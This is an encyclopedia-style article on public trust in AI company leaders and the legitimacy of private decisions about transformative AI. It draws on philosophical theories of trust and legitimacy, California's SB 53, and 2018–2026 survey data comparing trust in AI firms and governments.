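# Public trust in technology leaders and the question of who should govern transformative AI

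## Who decides about advanced AI, and what it means to trust them

Public trust in technology leaders is people's willingness to depend on the heads of technology companies, and on the companies themselves, in matters that the public cannot easily check. These matters are unusually large in artificial intelligence (AI), where a few private companies train the most capable systems, decide how they behave and choose when the public may use them. Pollsters ask whether people trust these companies and their leaders, while political philosophers ask whether a company has the right to make such decisions for people who never agreed to it. A poll cannot settle the philosophers' question, because someone can have the public's trust without having the right to decide, or the reverse.

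### Transformative AI and frontier developers

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* contrasts this term, which describes a system's effects, with artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which describe what a system can do. A system that matched humans at every intellectual task but never left the laboratory would be generally intelligent but not transformative, while a narrower system that sped up most scientific research might be transformative.

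The term "transformative AI" is vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions and rates all of them as somewhat ambiguous. Allan Dafoe's refers to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power but sets no standard for "radical". Michael Horowitz's covers everything between AI that performs a single narrow task and superintelligence. Even the comparison with the industrial revolution doesn't specify how to recognise a change of similar size. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter his organisation's definition misunderstand it. Some writers use the term more loosely, for changes on the scale of electricity. The industrial revolution sets a higher bar, which suits the question of who should govern AI because doubts about private decision-making grow with the size of the change.

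A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. In October 2026, the main American ones are OpenAI (led by Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (whose laboratory Google DeepMind is led by Demis Hassabis), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), and Elon Musk's xAI, also called SpaceXAI. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, founded by Liang Wenfeng, also train large general models. Whether they count as frontier developers depends on how close to the best a model has to be.

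Lawmakers need a measurable definition of a frontier developer. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most advanced models, applies to any entity that "trained or initiated the training" of a model using more than a set amount of computing power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A company counts as a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, only if its revenue also passes a threshold, which legislators raised from $100 million to $500 million while considering the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. This legal definition stays fixed until someone amends it, even as the everyday meaning of "frontier" changes with the technology. As computing power gets cheaper, the law could come to cover companies that nobody would describe as leading the field.

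### The decisions at issue

The dispute over who should govern transformative AI concerns a handful of decisions, most of which come up again with every new model.

- **What to train.** The company's leaders and senior researchers choose the size of a model, the data it learns from and the abilities they want it to have, within the limits that money and computer chips set.
- **What the model will refuse.** Company staff write rules of conduct, for example on requests about weapons, and train the model to follow them.
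- **Who gets access.** The company chooses between the general public, paying customers and a short list of approved users. If it publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model run, it hands this decision to anyone who downloads them.
- **When to release.** The company's leaders set the date, after whatever tests they or the law require.
- **When to stop.** The company's leaders decide whether to pause training, withdraw a model or give up a project, unless a court or regulator with power over them steps in.

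SB 53 shows how a law can influence these decisions while leaving them to the company. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for handling the risks of their models, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports, and they face civil penalties for violations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. An earlier draft set no particular standards for a developer's plans, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. It only required the developer to explain whether and how it managed the risk of an event that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Legislators later removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. A company under such a law must describe how it makes decisions but still makes them itself, so how far outsiders can depend on it to decide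 well is a practical question.

### Trust, and how it differs from reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on someone for a particular matter, expecting competence and good intent. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make someone deserve that trust, whether or not they receive it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person one might trust. Colleagues may suspect a trustworthy engineer for years, while a swindler needs people to trust him even though he doesn't deserve it.

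People seldom trust anyone without limit. The political theorist Russell Hardin described trust as a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X. Leaving out X causes a good deal of confusion about trust in AI companies. Someone may trust a company to supply a chatbot that gives sound cooking advice, but not to judge whether a model that could help design a pathogen is safe to release. A survey question about whether people trust the company leaves each respondent to choose the X, and different respondents may choose different ones.

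Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) puts the relation slightly differently, as "A trusts B with valued thing C", and distinguishes mere reliance from trust, which is reliance on another person's good will. In her example, customers may have to keep buying from a shop where someone has poisoned the food. They can count on the shopkeeper to take precautions because he wants to keep his profits, and on new security guards to frighten off the poisoner, without needing to trust anyone. When trust fails, those who trusted can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his walks, would have been disappointed but not let down if he had overslept one day. Baier first defines trust as accepting vulnerability to ill will that one thinks possible but does not expect.

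The distinction between relying on someone and trusting them also applies to a company that trains AI models. A customer who expects the company to behave well because it fears lawsuits is relying on it. She trusts it only if she also thinks the people in charge would rather not harm her. The difference matters when the incentives change, for instance when a rival is about to release first and caution puts the company at a disadvantage. If she was relying only on the old incentives, she no longer has a reason to expect the company to behave well.

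Baier also observed that good will does not entitle a person to take charge of things she was not entrusted with. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind her motives, because the parents entrusted her only with their child. Similarly, customers who trust a company with their letters and homework have not thereby entrusted it with the care of the labour market.

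Philosophers have objected that relying on someone's good will is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes that people trust strangers without assuming any warmth in them, and that a confidence trickster counts on his victim's good will without trusting her. Katherine Hawley based trust on commitment instead. In her example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a colleague always brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers. The eater relies on the colleague but does not trust him to provide lunch, because he never committed to doing so. Hawley's account suits organisations well, because it is easier to say what a company has promised than what it feels.

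*Trust and Trustworthiness* (Hardin, 2002) bases trust on interests. In the central case, I trust you because you want our relationship to continue, which gives you a reason of your own to take my interests into account. My interests are, in Hardin's word, "encapsulated" in yours. Trust on this view is a judgement about another party's incentives and requires no affection. The standard objection concerns a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he enjoys daydreaming about them. He wants the relationship to continue and looks after most of their interests, yet the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. According to the objection, Hardin's account describes reliability but misses what trust adds to it.

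Hardin's account of trust has another difficulty when applied to AI. A company has reason to keep its subscribers, but it has no continuing relationship with people who have never used its products, and a release may affect them as much as it affects subscribers. Hardin's ground for trust is therefore weakest among people who have the least to do with the company.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

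Research on organisations has used a definition close to Baier's. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. Three qualities of the trusted party give grounds for trust. Ability is competence in the matter at hand, and benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster. Mayer and colleagues define the third, integrity, as keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

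A company can have ability, benevolence or integrity without having the other two. A frontier developer might have the best engineers in the world and little concern for anyone outside its customer base. Its leaders might wish everybody well but be unable to predict what their next model will do. They might also hold firmly to a principle that much of the public rejects, such as that powerful AI should arrive as fast as possible, and people who reject the principle will not see this as integrity. When a poll shows low trust in a company, it matters a great deal which shortcoming people have in mind, because better engineering would fix only a lack of ability.

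Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. People can cooperate with a party they distrust if someone else will punish it for cheating, or if they have no alternative. The number of people who use a chatbot is therefore poor evidence of trust in its maker, since an employee may use it because her employer requires it. A party can also be predictable without being trusted. If a manager always punishes people who bring him bad news, his staff can predict his reaction and learn to keep quiet. People also differ in their general readiness to trust others, which Mayer and colleagues call the propensity to trust. It has the most influence when a person knows little about the party in question, as most people know little about most AI companies. Answers to a survey question about an AI company may therefore partly reflect how trusting the respondents are in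 general.

The model describes one person's trust in another within an organisation, which is very different from a whole population's attitude to a company. The paper that introduced the model criticised research for shifting between levels of analysis. The model's three qualities still make a good checklist, but they are not a tested theory of public opinion.

### Well-placed trust and accountability

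Raising trust is a strange goal if trust can go to the wrong people. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher O'Neill says she would aim for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. Her example is Bernard Madoff, whose clients suffered because they trusted him too much with their savings. Distrusting the trustworthy also does harm. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill mentions parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly thought it more dangerous than the diseases.

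This is why O'Neill criticises polls about trust. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI survey in Britain, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures record attitudes to a type of person. Someone who distrusts bank managers in general may have good reason to trust her own, whom she knows something about. The figures also give no useful evidence about who is trustworthy. Such evidence is hard to get, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. O'Neill compares inferring trustworthiness from trust to an advertisement's false claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

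Evidence of honesty, competence and reliability would help people place trust well, and one way to produce it is accountability, the duty to answer to someone who can impose consequences. According to O'Neill, accountability works in two ways. It gives people in power a reason to behave, since they may suffer if they do not. It also gives outsiders indirect evidence, as when an investor who cannot read a company's books looks for a clean audit. Many systems create poor incentives because their targets distort the work they are meant to measure, and many fail to inform outsiders because only experts can follow the reports. O'Neill notes that accountability in public life grew more elaborate over two or three decades in which reported trust fell. She admits that nobody has properly investigated why, so the pattern is a warning but does not prove that accountability destroys trust.

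Her two tests apply to the duties in SB 53. Readers can hold a company to the risk framework it publishes. Without an independent audit, though, they depend on the company's own description, and few members of the public can judge whether a technical test for dangerous abilities was good.

### Legitimacy

Even if a company deserved trust on every count, it might not have the right to decide. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind or endanger others, and perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) treats the first as the normative concept of legitimacy and the second as the descriptive one. The descriptive concept comes mainly from the sociologist Max Weber, who considered a regime legitimate if its people believed in it. He traced that belief to long tradition, charisma (faith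 in the person of the ruler), and confidence in legality. Philosophers call a body a de facto authority when it claims the right to rule and enough people go along, whether or not it has that right.

Most of this theory concerns states. *Legitimacy*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, calls political legitimacy the fundamental standard for evaluating governance in all its forms, and the bodies it mentions are states, international agencies and municipalities. A company that releases a model gives the public no orders, so theories about commands and obedience fit it only loosely. But it can expose people to a danger they did not choose, and the definition covers that case with the words "or endanger".

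An act may be legal because a legislature considered and approved it, or because no legislature has addressed it yet. In the second case, a company that goes ahead breaks no law, but nobody has authorised it to act. Legality is not always enough to make a government legitimate either. John Locke held that an authority that overrides natural law, the moral law that binds everyone before any state exists, is illegitimate even if its subjects have consented.

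Legitimacy is harder to separate from good results, and philosophers disagree about how far to do so. Philip Pettit holds that a state that imposes a social order improperly is illegitimate even if the order is just. John Simmons distinguishes whether states in general are justified from whether a particular state is legitimate. Having a state may be morally better than having none, but that gives no actual state a right over a person who has not consented. By the same reasoning, proof that the world is better off with advanced AI than without it would not show which company, if any, may decide for everyone else.

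Joseph Raz gives results more weight. He argues that an authority is justified if people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, when they follow its directives than when they rely on their own judgement. A doctor's instructions about medicine are an example. Someone who accepts this view can argue that expertise partly supports a right to decide. A single lucky success would not be enough, because it does not show that following the authority is likely to serve people better.

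### An admired founder and an unpopular legislature

Imagine a founder whose products have worked well for twenty years and whose conduct nobody can fault. In a poll, 70% of the public say they trust her. Her company is about to release a system that may change how most people earn a living, and no law prevents the release.

Her trustworthiness may be real, although the evidence for it comes from matters other than this one. Her perceived legitimacy may also be high, which Weber's concept of charisma would explain. Her right to decide is harder to establish, because no electorate chose her, no statute gave her the task, and the people who will lose their jobs did not agree to her choice. Her customers did buy her products, and some philosophers think that people tacitly consent to a government by continuing to live in its country. But subscribing to a chatbot is weaker evidence of consent,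 and it covers only subscribers. Under theories that base legitimacy on consent, or on an equal say for those affected, she therefore lacks the right to decide. Under Raz's theory she might have it, if she can show that people do better by following her judgement than their own. The poll does not support her right under any of these theories, because the 70% who said they trusted her were not appointing her to anything.

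Now imagine a fairly elected legislature that 15% of the public say they trust. It passes a law to delay the release. Many voters think its members are ignorant about computers, and a good number think they are dishonest. If these voters are right, the law could be a bad one. But every adult could take part in the election that gave the members their seats, and voters can remove them at the next one. Under theories that base legitimacy on participation, they would have the right to decide. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust, so he would not deny them that right just because the law was bad.

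The low figure might not show low perceived legitimacy. A voter can despise the members of a parliament and still think that parliament, not a company, should settle the matter. Distrust is a normal part of representative government. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on trust notes that the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they are trusting that person. Regular elections and audits let citizens hand over power without thinking well of those who receive it.

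Distrust can still be evidence that an institution lacks legitimacy. If people distrust a legislature because it rigged the vote, the rigging counts against its legitimacy, and their distrust is a clue to it. Tommie Shelby has argued that political institutions often lack legitimacy from the point of view of oppressed minorities, who rightly see the social order as unjust. A poll that reported only the national average could hide their view. David Beetham's position lies between Weber's and the purely normative one. He holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not simply when people believe it is legitimate. On that view, pollsters would learn most by asking people by what principle someone should make decisions about AI, not just whom they like.

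### Terms for reading a survey

Pollsters survey a sample of people to estimate how a larger population, such as all adults in a country, would answer. Samples rarely match the population. Suppose graduates make up half of a sample but only 35% of adults, and 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else trust a certain company. The raw result is 50%. Weighting corrects the balance by counting each graduate as 0.7 of a person and each of the others as 1.3, which lowers the result to 47%. Pollsters can weight only for traits they have measured. If people who like technology are more likely to answer, and the pollster doesn't know how many such people there are in the population, weighting can't correct the resulting error.

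The margin of error shows how far a survey result may differ from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of n people, a share p giving a certain answer has a usual 95% margin of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and an even split, that is about 3 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 100 people in the same survey it is nearly 10 points, so a striking figure for, say, young men in one region may mean very little. The change between two surveys of 1,000 people has a margin of about 4.4 points, since both results can be off. Weighting usually widens these margins somewhat, and the formula doesn't include errors caused by badly worded questions.

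A margin of error also assumes random selection. Many surveys draw on a panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to answer questions. The organisers of a probability-based panel invite people at random, often from a list of addresses. An opt-in panel consists of people who chose to join, usually online and for a small reward. Even a randomly selected panel can be unrepresentative, because many of those invited say no. But members of an opt-in panel have no known chance of selection, so a margin of error for its results assumes that weighting has made the volunteers resemble everyone else. This is a particular worry for surveys about AI, because people who answer online surveys for money probably use computers more than the average adult does.

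When most people have barely heard of a company, survey results on trust depend partly on how pollsters handle "don't know" answers. Suppose 30% trust the company, 40% distrust it and 30% don't know. If the pollster leaves out the last group, the results become 43% trust and 57% distrust, which overstates both. Some pollsters don't offer a "don't know" option, so respondents with no opinion must pick a side or skip the question. These choices alone can make two surveys taken in the same week differ by ten points or more.

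## What surveys find about trust in AI companies

Recent American surveys put trust in AI between 15% and 37%. Much of the spread comes from what pollsters ask people to trust, which may be an AI product, a business that uses AI, the company that builds it, or that company as a maker of rules for everyone else. Academics also blur these distinctions. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and counted more than 100 uses of the word "trust" in the average paper, although only about a tenth of the studies were specifically about trust. The word sometimes meant confidence that a system works, and sometimes confidence in its developers or in the institution using it.

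### Products, users, builders and rule-makers

The broadest questions concern AI itself. According to YouGov (2026), 35% of Americans trusted AI a fair amount or more in February 2026, while 58% did not trust it much or at all. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, found that 37% trusted AI a lot or some in May, and that the share who did not trust it at all had risen from 27% to 36% since the previous August. People answering such questions may be thinking of a chatbot that gets its facts wrong rather than of how its maker behaves.

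Gallup and Bentley University ask whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% said "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 but more than in 2023 or 2024. These businesses include banks, shops and employers, so the answers may not reflect trust in AI companies. For example, someone who suspects a supermarket of using AI to raise its prices may have no opinion of OpenAI.

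Pew Research Center (2026) came closer to measuring trust in frontier developers by asking how much confidence people have in American companies to "develop and use" AI responsibly, though that wording also covers companies that only use AI, such as supermarkets. A third of adults had at least some confidence, and 59% had little or none. Anthropic (2026) asked about authority rather than conduct, and 15% of Americans in its survey said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology develops and how people use it.

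| Survey | Whom or what people trust, and to do what | Answers | Sample and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | AI | 35% a fair amount or more; 58% not much or not at all | US adults, 13–16 February 2026 |
| Laughlin | AI, in general | 15% a lot; 22% some; 27% a little; 36% not at all | 1,048 US adults, 6 May 2026 |
| Gallup | Businesses, to use AI responsibly | 27% a lot or some | US adults, 2026 |
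| Laughlin | AI companies, to use AI responsibly | 14 points more say they cannot than say they can | 1,048 US adults, 6 May 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 2% a great deal; 6% quite a bit; 25% some; 38% not too much; 21% none; 6% not sure | 5,119 US adults, 17–23 February 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | The US government, to regulate the use of AI effectively | 1% a great deal; 4% quite a bit; 20% some; 41% not too much; 26% none; 7% not sure | The same 5,119 adults |
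| Anthropic | AI companies, to make decisions about AI's development and use | 15% trust them | 51,993 people aged 16 and over, 1 November–11 December 2025 |

Morning Consult also asks people every day whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. Its net trust score is the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. In the United States in the spring of 2026, ChatGPT scored +18, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, scored about +9. Familiarity may explain part of the gap, since a net score can rise just because more people have an opinion. Even so, a poll about a popular product doesn't reliably show what people think of the company behind it.

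### Why the figures differ

Reported trust in AI companies depends a good deal on how the answer "some" is counted. On Pew's five-step scale it is the middle answer, and the share of respondents with confidence in the companies is 33% if it is included and 8% if it isn't. Morning Consult's brand question has four steps, with "some" in the upper half, so the same lukewarm opinion looks more like approval. Headlines that add up the favourable answers seldom mention which answers the pollster counted as favourable.

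People without an opinion matter even more when the question names a company. In Morning Consult's figures for March and April 2026, 17% of Americans trusted Anthropic, 9% distrusted it, and the other 73% didn't know or had no opinion. For xAI, that last share was 80%. Across leading AI brands, trust averaged 25% and distrust 17%. But when Laughlin counted only people who knew each brand, AI had the tenth-highest distrust of 198 product categories, close to prescription medicines and social media. AI brands can be more trusted than distrusted and still rank high for distrust, because most consumer brands have many more admirers than critics. Since so many people have yet to form an opinion, a single scandal or a good product could change these results.

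The surveys differ on whether Americans trust AI companies more than the government. In Pew's survey, 33% expressed at least some confidence in the companies and 25% in the government as a regulator. Morning Consult put net trust to use AI responsibly at −14 for AI companies and −28 for the federal government. In Anthropic's survey, more people trusted the federal government (20%) than AI companies (15%).

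The results may differ because Pew and Morning Consult asked mainly about conduct, while Anthropic asked about decisions. A person can expect a company to handle its own technology fairly well and still object to it making decisions for everyone else. The three surveys also differ in dates, panels and answer options, so to test this explanation, a pollster would have to randomly split one sample and give each half a different wording.

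A December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters fits this explanation badly. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 28% chose the tech industry when asked who should oversee AI. That was the most popular answer, ahead of state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). But the three government options together drew 61%, more than twice the industry's share. Voters could also choose the industry because they think only engineers understand the technology, without expecting those engineers to put the public first.

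Pew's panel is probability-based, whereas YouGov and Morning Consult use opt-in panels. Anthropic gives a margin of error of only 0.6 points for its national results, based on 52,000 volunteers, but a larger sample of volunteers is no more representative of the public than a smaller one. The large sample is useful mainly for comparing states and small groups.

### A survey commissioned by a developer

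The Anthropic Public Record, a survey by the company that trains the Claude models, found that AI companies had the lowest rating of any institution listed. State and local government received 19%, international bodies 20% and independent experts 43%. Anthropic has a stake in what the public thinks of AI companies, but it probably wouldn't have published this result if it wanted flattery, and YouGov conducted the interviews.

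A sponsor can influence a survey in less obvious ways, by choosing which institutions to list, how to word the questions and which results to put at the top of the announcement. Anthropic used the same announcement to mention its policy proposals, which include mandatory independent safety tests and government power to block or recall dangerous systems. The finding that people distrust AI companies and want more regulation supports those proposals, so Anthropic has a reason to publicise it, though that doesn't make it false.

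The 15% is hard to interpret because the announcement paraphrases the question about trust and doesn't print the answer options. If people ticked the institutions they trusted, those who left AI companies unticked may have included many with no opinion. Anthropic also included people who skipped a question or answered "don't know" when calculating its percentages, which is reasonable but means that the other 85% did not necessarily all distrust AI companies.

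Surveys with other sponsors provide a partial check on these results. Anthropic found that 71% of Americans favour government involvement in developing and regulating AI. Polls by news organisations and a university centre, described below, found that about two-thirds of respondents say the government does too little. The claim that companies rank below the federal government has weaker support, since Pew and Morning Consult found the opposite.

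Survey sponsors that don't build AI can also have an interest in the results. Morning Consult sells brand tracking to businesses, and it may well gain subscribers by warning in its report that consumer distrust is a growing threat to the AI industry.

### How the same country can score 31% and 44%

In 2025, the research company Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field. In the same year, Pew found that 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. The obvious explanation for the difference is that Ipsos asked about regulating "responsibly" and Pew about regulating "effectively". A regulator might be careful and fair but achieve nothing, or get results by violating people's rights. Perhaps Americans think their government is better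 at getting results than at acting responsibly.

Pew's other surveys make this doubtful. In August 2024, 29% of respondents had at least some confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in February 2026, 25% did. Pew's results therefore range from 25% to 44%, even though every version of the question includes the word "effectively".

Other differences in Pew's wording look more important. The 2025 question (Pew Research Center, 2025) asked about trust in "countries and organizations" and named the United States, not its government. Someone who dislikes the current administration may still think well of the country. The 2025 scale also had four answers, two of them favourable ("a lot of trust" and "some trust"), plus a "not sure" option. In 2024 and 2026, "some" was the middle of five steps. The dates may matter too, because a new president took office in January 2025.

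Ipsos's survey uses another format, reporting how many people agree with statements such as that AI products make them nervous. Agreeing that one trusts the government may take more conviction than reporting "some trust" on a scale. A Fox News poll from June 2025 measured confidence instead. *Voter sentiment on AI improves, but skepticism remains* reports that 38% of registered voters were confident that the government could properly regulate AI, and 62% were not.

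A journalist who compared Ipsos's 31% with a later Pew figure of 44% could easily report a recovery in trust that never happened. It is safer to track opinion over time with one pollster that asks the same question in the same way.

### Trust in other countries

In an Ipsos survey of adults in 30 countries, Americans were the least likely to trust their own government to regulate AI. The share who did was 32% in Japan, 33% in Hungary and 39% in Great Britain, compared with 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. The global average was 54%. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covered 25 countries, found that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, but the United States did not rank last. In Greece, which Ipsos did not include, the share was 22%.

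The two surveys agree closely on Indonesia (74% in Pew's) but differ on India, where Ipsos found 65% and Pew 89%, and on Germany, where Ipsos found 49% and Pew about two-thirds. The broad pattern therefore matters more than any one country's rank. Southeast Asians trust their governments with AI much more than North Americans do, and trust varies widely across Europe.

Fewer surveys compare trust in the companies. Morning Consult's ratings of ChatGPT in 28 countries show an even wider spread. Net trust was +80 in Nigeria and +73 in India, but +11 in Britain, +7 in Australia and +3 in Canada. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust rose in most of the countries with a reported trend but fell in the United States, Canada and Australia. Older people were usually the most suspicious, but in the United States people aged 18 to 29 were nearly as distrustful as those over 65.

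Higher reported trust in AI companies among Nigerians than among Canadians is weak evidence that the companies treat Nigerians better. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger, educated people in cities. Stanford HAI mentions this problem in a University of Melbourne survey of 47 countries, whose Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, and some may hesitate to criticise their government to a stranger.

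Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own country (44%). Because the largest American and Chinese developers sell their systems around the world, many of their users don't trust the regulator in the developer's home country.

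### What has changed since 2018

Discussions of American opinion usually start with *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, a 2019 report by the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. It is based on a YouGov survey of 2,000 adults in June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. About 44% had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, compared with 50% for university researchers and 49% for the American military. More than four in ten had no confidence at all in Facebook. The survey listed OpenAI as an example of a non-profit organisation.

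The difference between 44% in 2018 and Pew's 33% in 2026 may not mean that trust in the companies has fallen, because the surveys' wording, scales and panels differ. Respondents were probably also picturing different things. Someone rating "tech companies" in 2018 might have been thinking mostly of search engines and social media. The share of Americans who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026, by which time about half of adults used chatbots.

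Surveys that repeat their questions do not show a steady decline in trust. Pew found that 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in AI companies in both 2024 and 2026. Gallup's measure of trust in businesses that use AI rose for two years before slipping in 2026. Morning Consult's average net trust in ten AI brands rose to about 12 in October 2025, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin notes that this decline coincided with news of layoffs, deepfakes and mental-health incidents involving chatbots, although the timing alone can't establish that the news caused it.

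Survey respondents still rate experts with no product to sell above AI companies. In 2018 those experts were university researchers, and in Anthropic's survey they were independent experts. The gap between the parties, however, has widened. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in AI companies in 2024. By 2026 the figures were 53% for Republicans and 65% for Democrats.

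### Who trusts AI companies

Views now differ clearly by party, and views of the government changed even more than views of the companies. In August 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. In February 2026, with Donald Trump as president, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in its 2025 survey. In many countries, supporters of the governing parties were more likely to trust their nation's ability to regulate AI.

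The swap in the American figures is stronger evidence of a cause than most survey results, because Pew asked the same question before and after the presidency changed hands and the two parties moved in opposite directions. It is not proof, because the government's AI policy changed at the same time. It is less clear why Democrats also turned against the companies, though they may have come to see the industry as an ally of the administration. In *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), published by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the largest technology companies, 49% of respondents said Big Tech benefits most when the president makes AI policy, and only 7% said ordinary consumers and families did. Those figures cover all respondents, so they cannot show why Democrats in particular changed their views.

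In the same poll, 36% of respondents had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the Trump administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, and 39% had none at all. Naming the administration may have made answers more extreme in both directions. The order of the questions may have had the same effect, because respondents had just been asked whether the administration was too close to Big Tech.

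Age is less clearly related to trust. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year. In Morning Consult's brand ratings, Generation Z was the least trusting, with a net score of 4, but millennials, the next generation up, were the most trusting, with 18. Income matters at least as much. People earning $100,000 or more gave AI companies a net rating of +11 for responsible use, while those earning under $50,000 gave them −22.

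People who use AI more tend to trust its makers more. In Anthropic's survey, the 6% who used it every day both at work and at home trusted every institution on the list more than other respondents did, including AI companies. Experience may have reassured them, but they were also younger, more often male, more urban and better educated than average, and nearly two-thirds described themselves as early adopters of technology. People who already like new technology would be quicker to start using AI and more willing to trust the companies behind it, even if using it had no effect on anyone's trust.

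National trends give little support to the idea that using AI makes people trust AI companies more. According to Pew, the share of adults using chatbots rose from about 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though the question wording changed slightly, while confidence in the companies did not change. Young adults use AI more than older adults and are more pessimistic about it. Using AI may still make individuals more trusting while bad news makes everyone less so. Surveys that follow the same people over time, or experiments that give AI tools to a random half of a group, could separate these two effects.

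General attitudes to science probably explain some of these differences. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of whether someone thought AI was good for humanity. Trust in institutions mattered too, but differently from place to place. People may welcome AI because they trust their institutions to manage it, or because they distrust those institutions and hope that machines will do better. The researchers could not distinguish these motives with their data, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed. The study also concerns views of AI's value to humanity rather than trust in AI companies.

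### Wanting rules from a government people distrust

Two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many say it has done too little to regulate it. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a probability-based panel whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In February and March, 65% said too little, and in June and July, 68% did. Most of the roughly 1,300 people in each survey took part in both. The rise was too small to distinguish from chance (95% confidence interval −2 to +7 points). By comparison, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain.

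Later polls found similar results. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll questioned 2,545 adults from a probability-based panel between 9 and 13 October 2026. Two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. An AP-NORC poll, reported in Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*, found that about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

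These views may not contradict each other. People who want more regulation because they think the government has barely tried to regulate AI also have good reason to doubt that it regulates AI effectively. Differences by party fit this explanation. Democrats were the most likely to lack confidence in the government's regulation (74% in Pew's survey) and to say it had done too little (80% in Annenberg's summer survey). Many of them may lack confidence because they see inaction under a president they oppose.

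Partisan frustration cannot fully explain these views, though, because many people want regulation from a government they doubt even when their own party runs it. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. In 2026, under a Republican president, 61% of Republicans lacked that confidence. In the ABC poll, 54% of Republicans said their party's administration was not doing enough.

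Another explanation is that people want checks on power and do not expect to find one ruler they can trust with it. On this view, they support regulation for the same reason they support audits and courts. Some of Anthropic's results fit this explanation. When respondents chose up to three ways to make AI benefit humanity, 47% picked legal liability for companies and 29% picked independent watchdogs with real power. Liability lets people sue a company that harms them, whoever is in government. But 44% picked putting safety before growth, which a company could do by itself.

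Polls also suggest that the public does not clearly favour either political party to handle AI. In the ABC poll, 26% of Americans trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 19% trusted the Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither. An NBC News poll from early March, described in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), had the Republicans at 20% and the Democrats at 19%, while 33% said neither was doing a good job and 24% said they were about the same. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found a small Democratic advantage in October, with many people unsure or trusting neither party.

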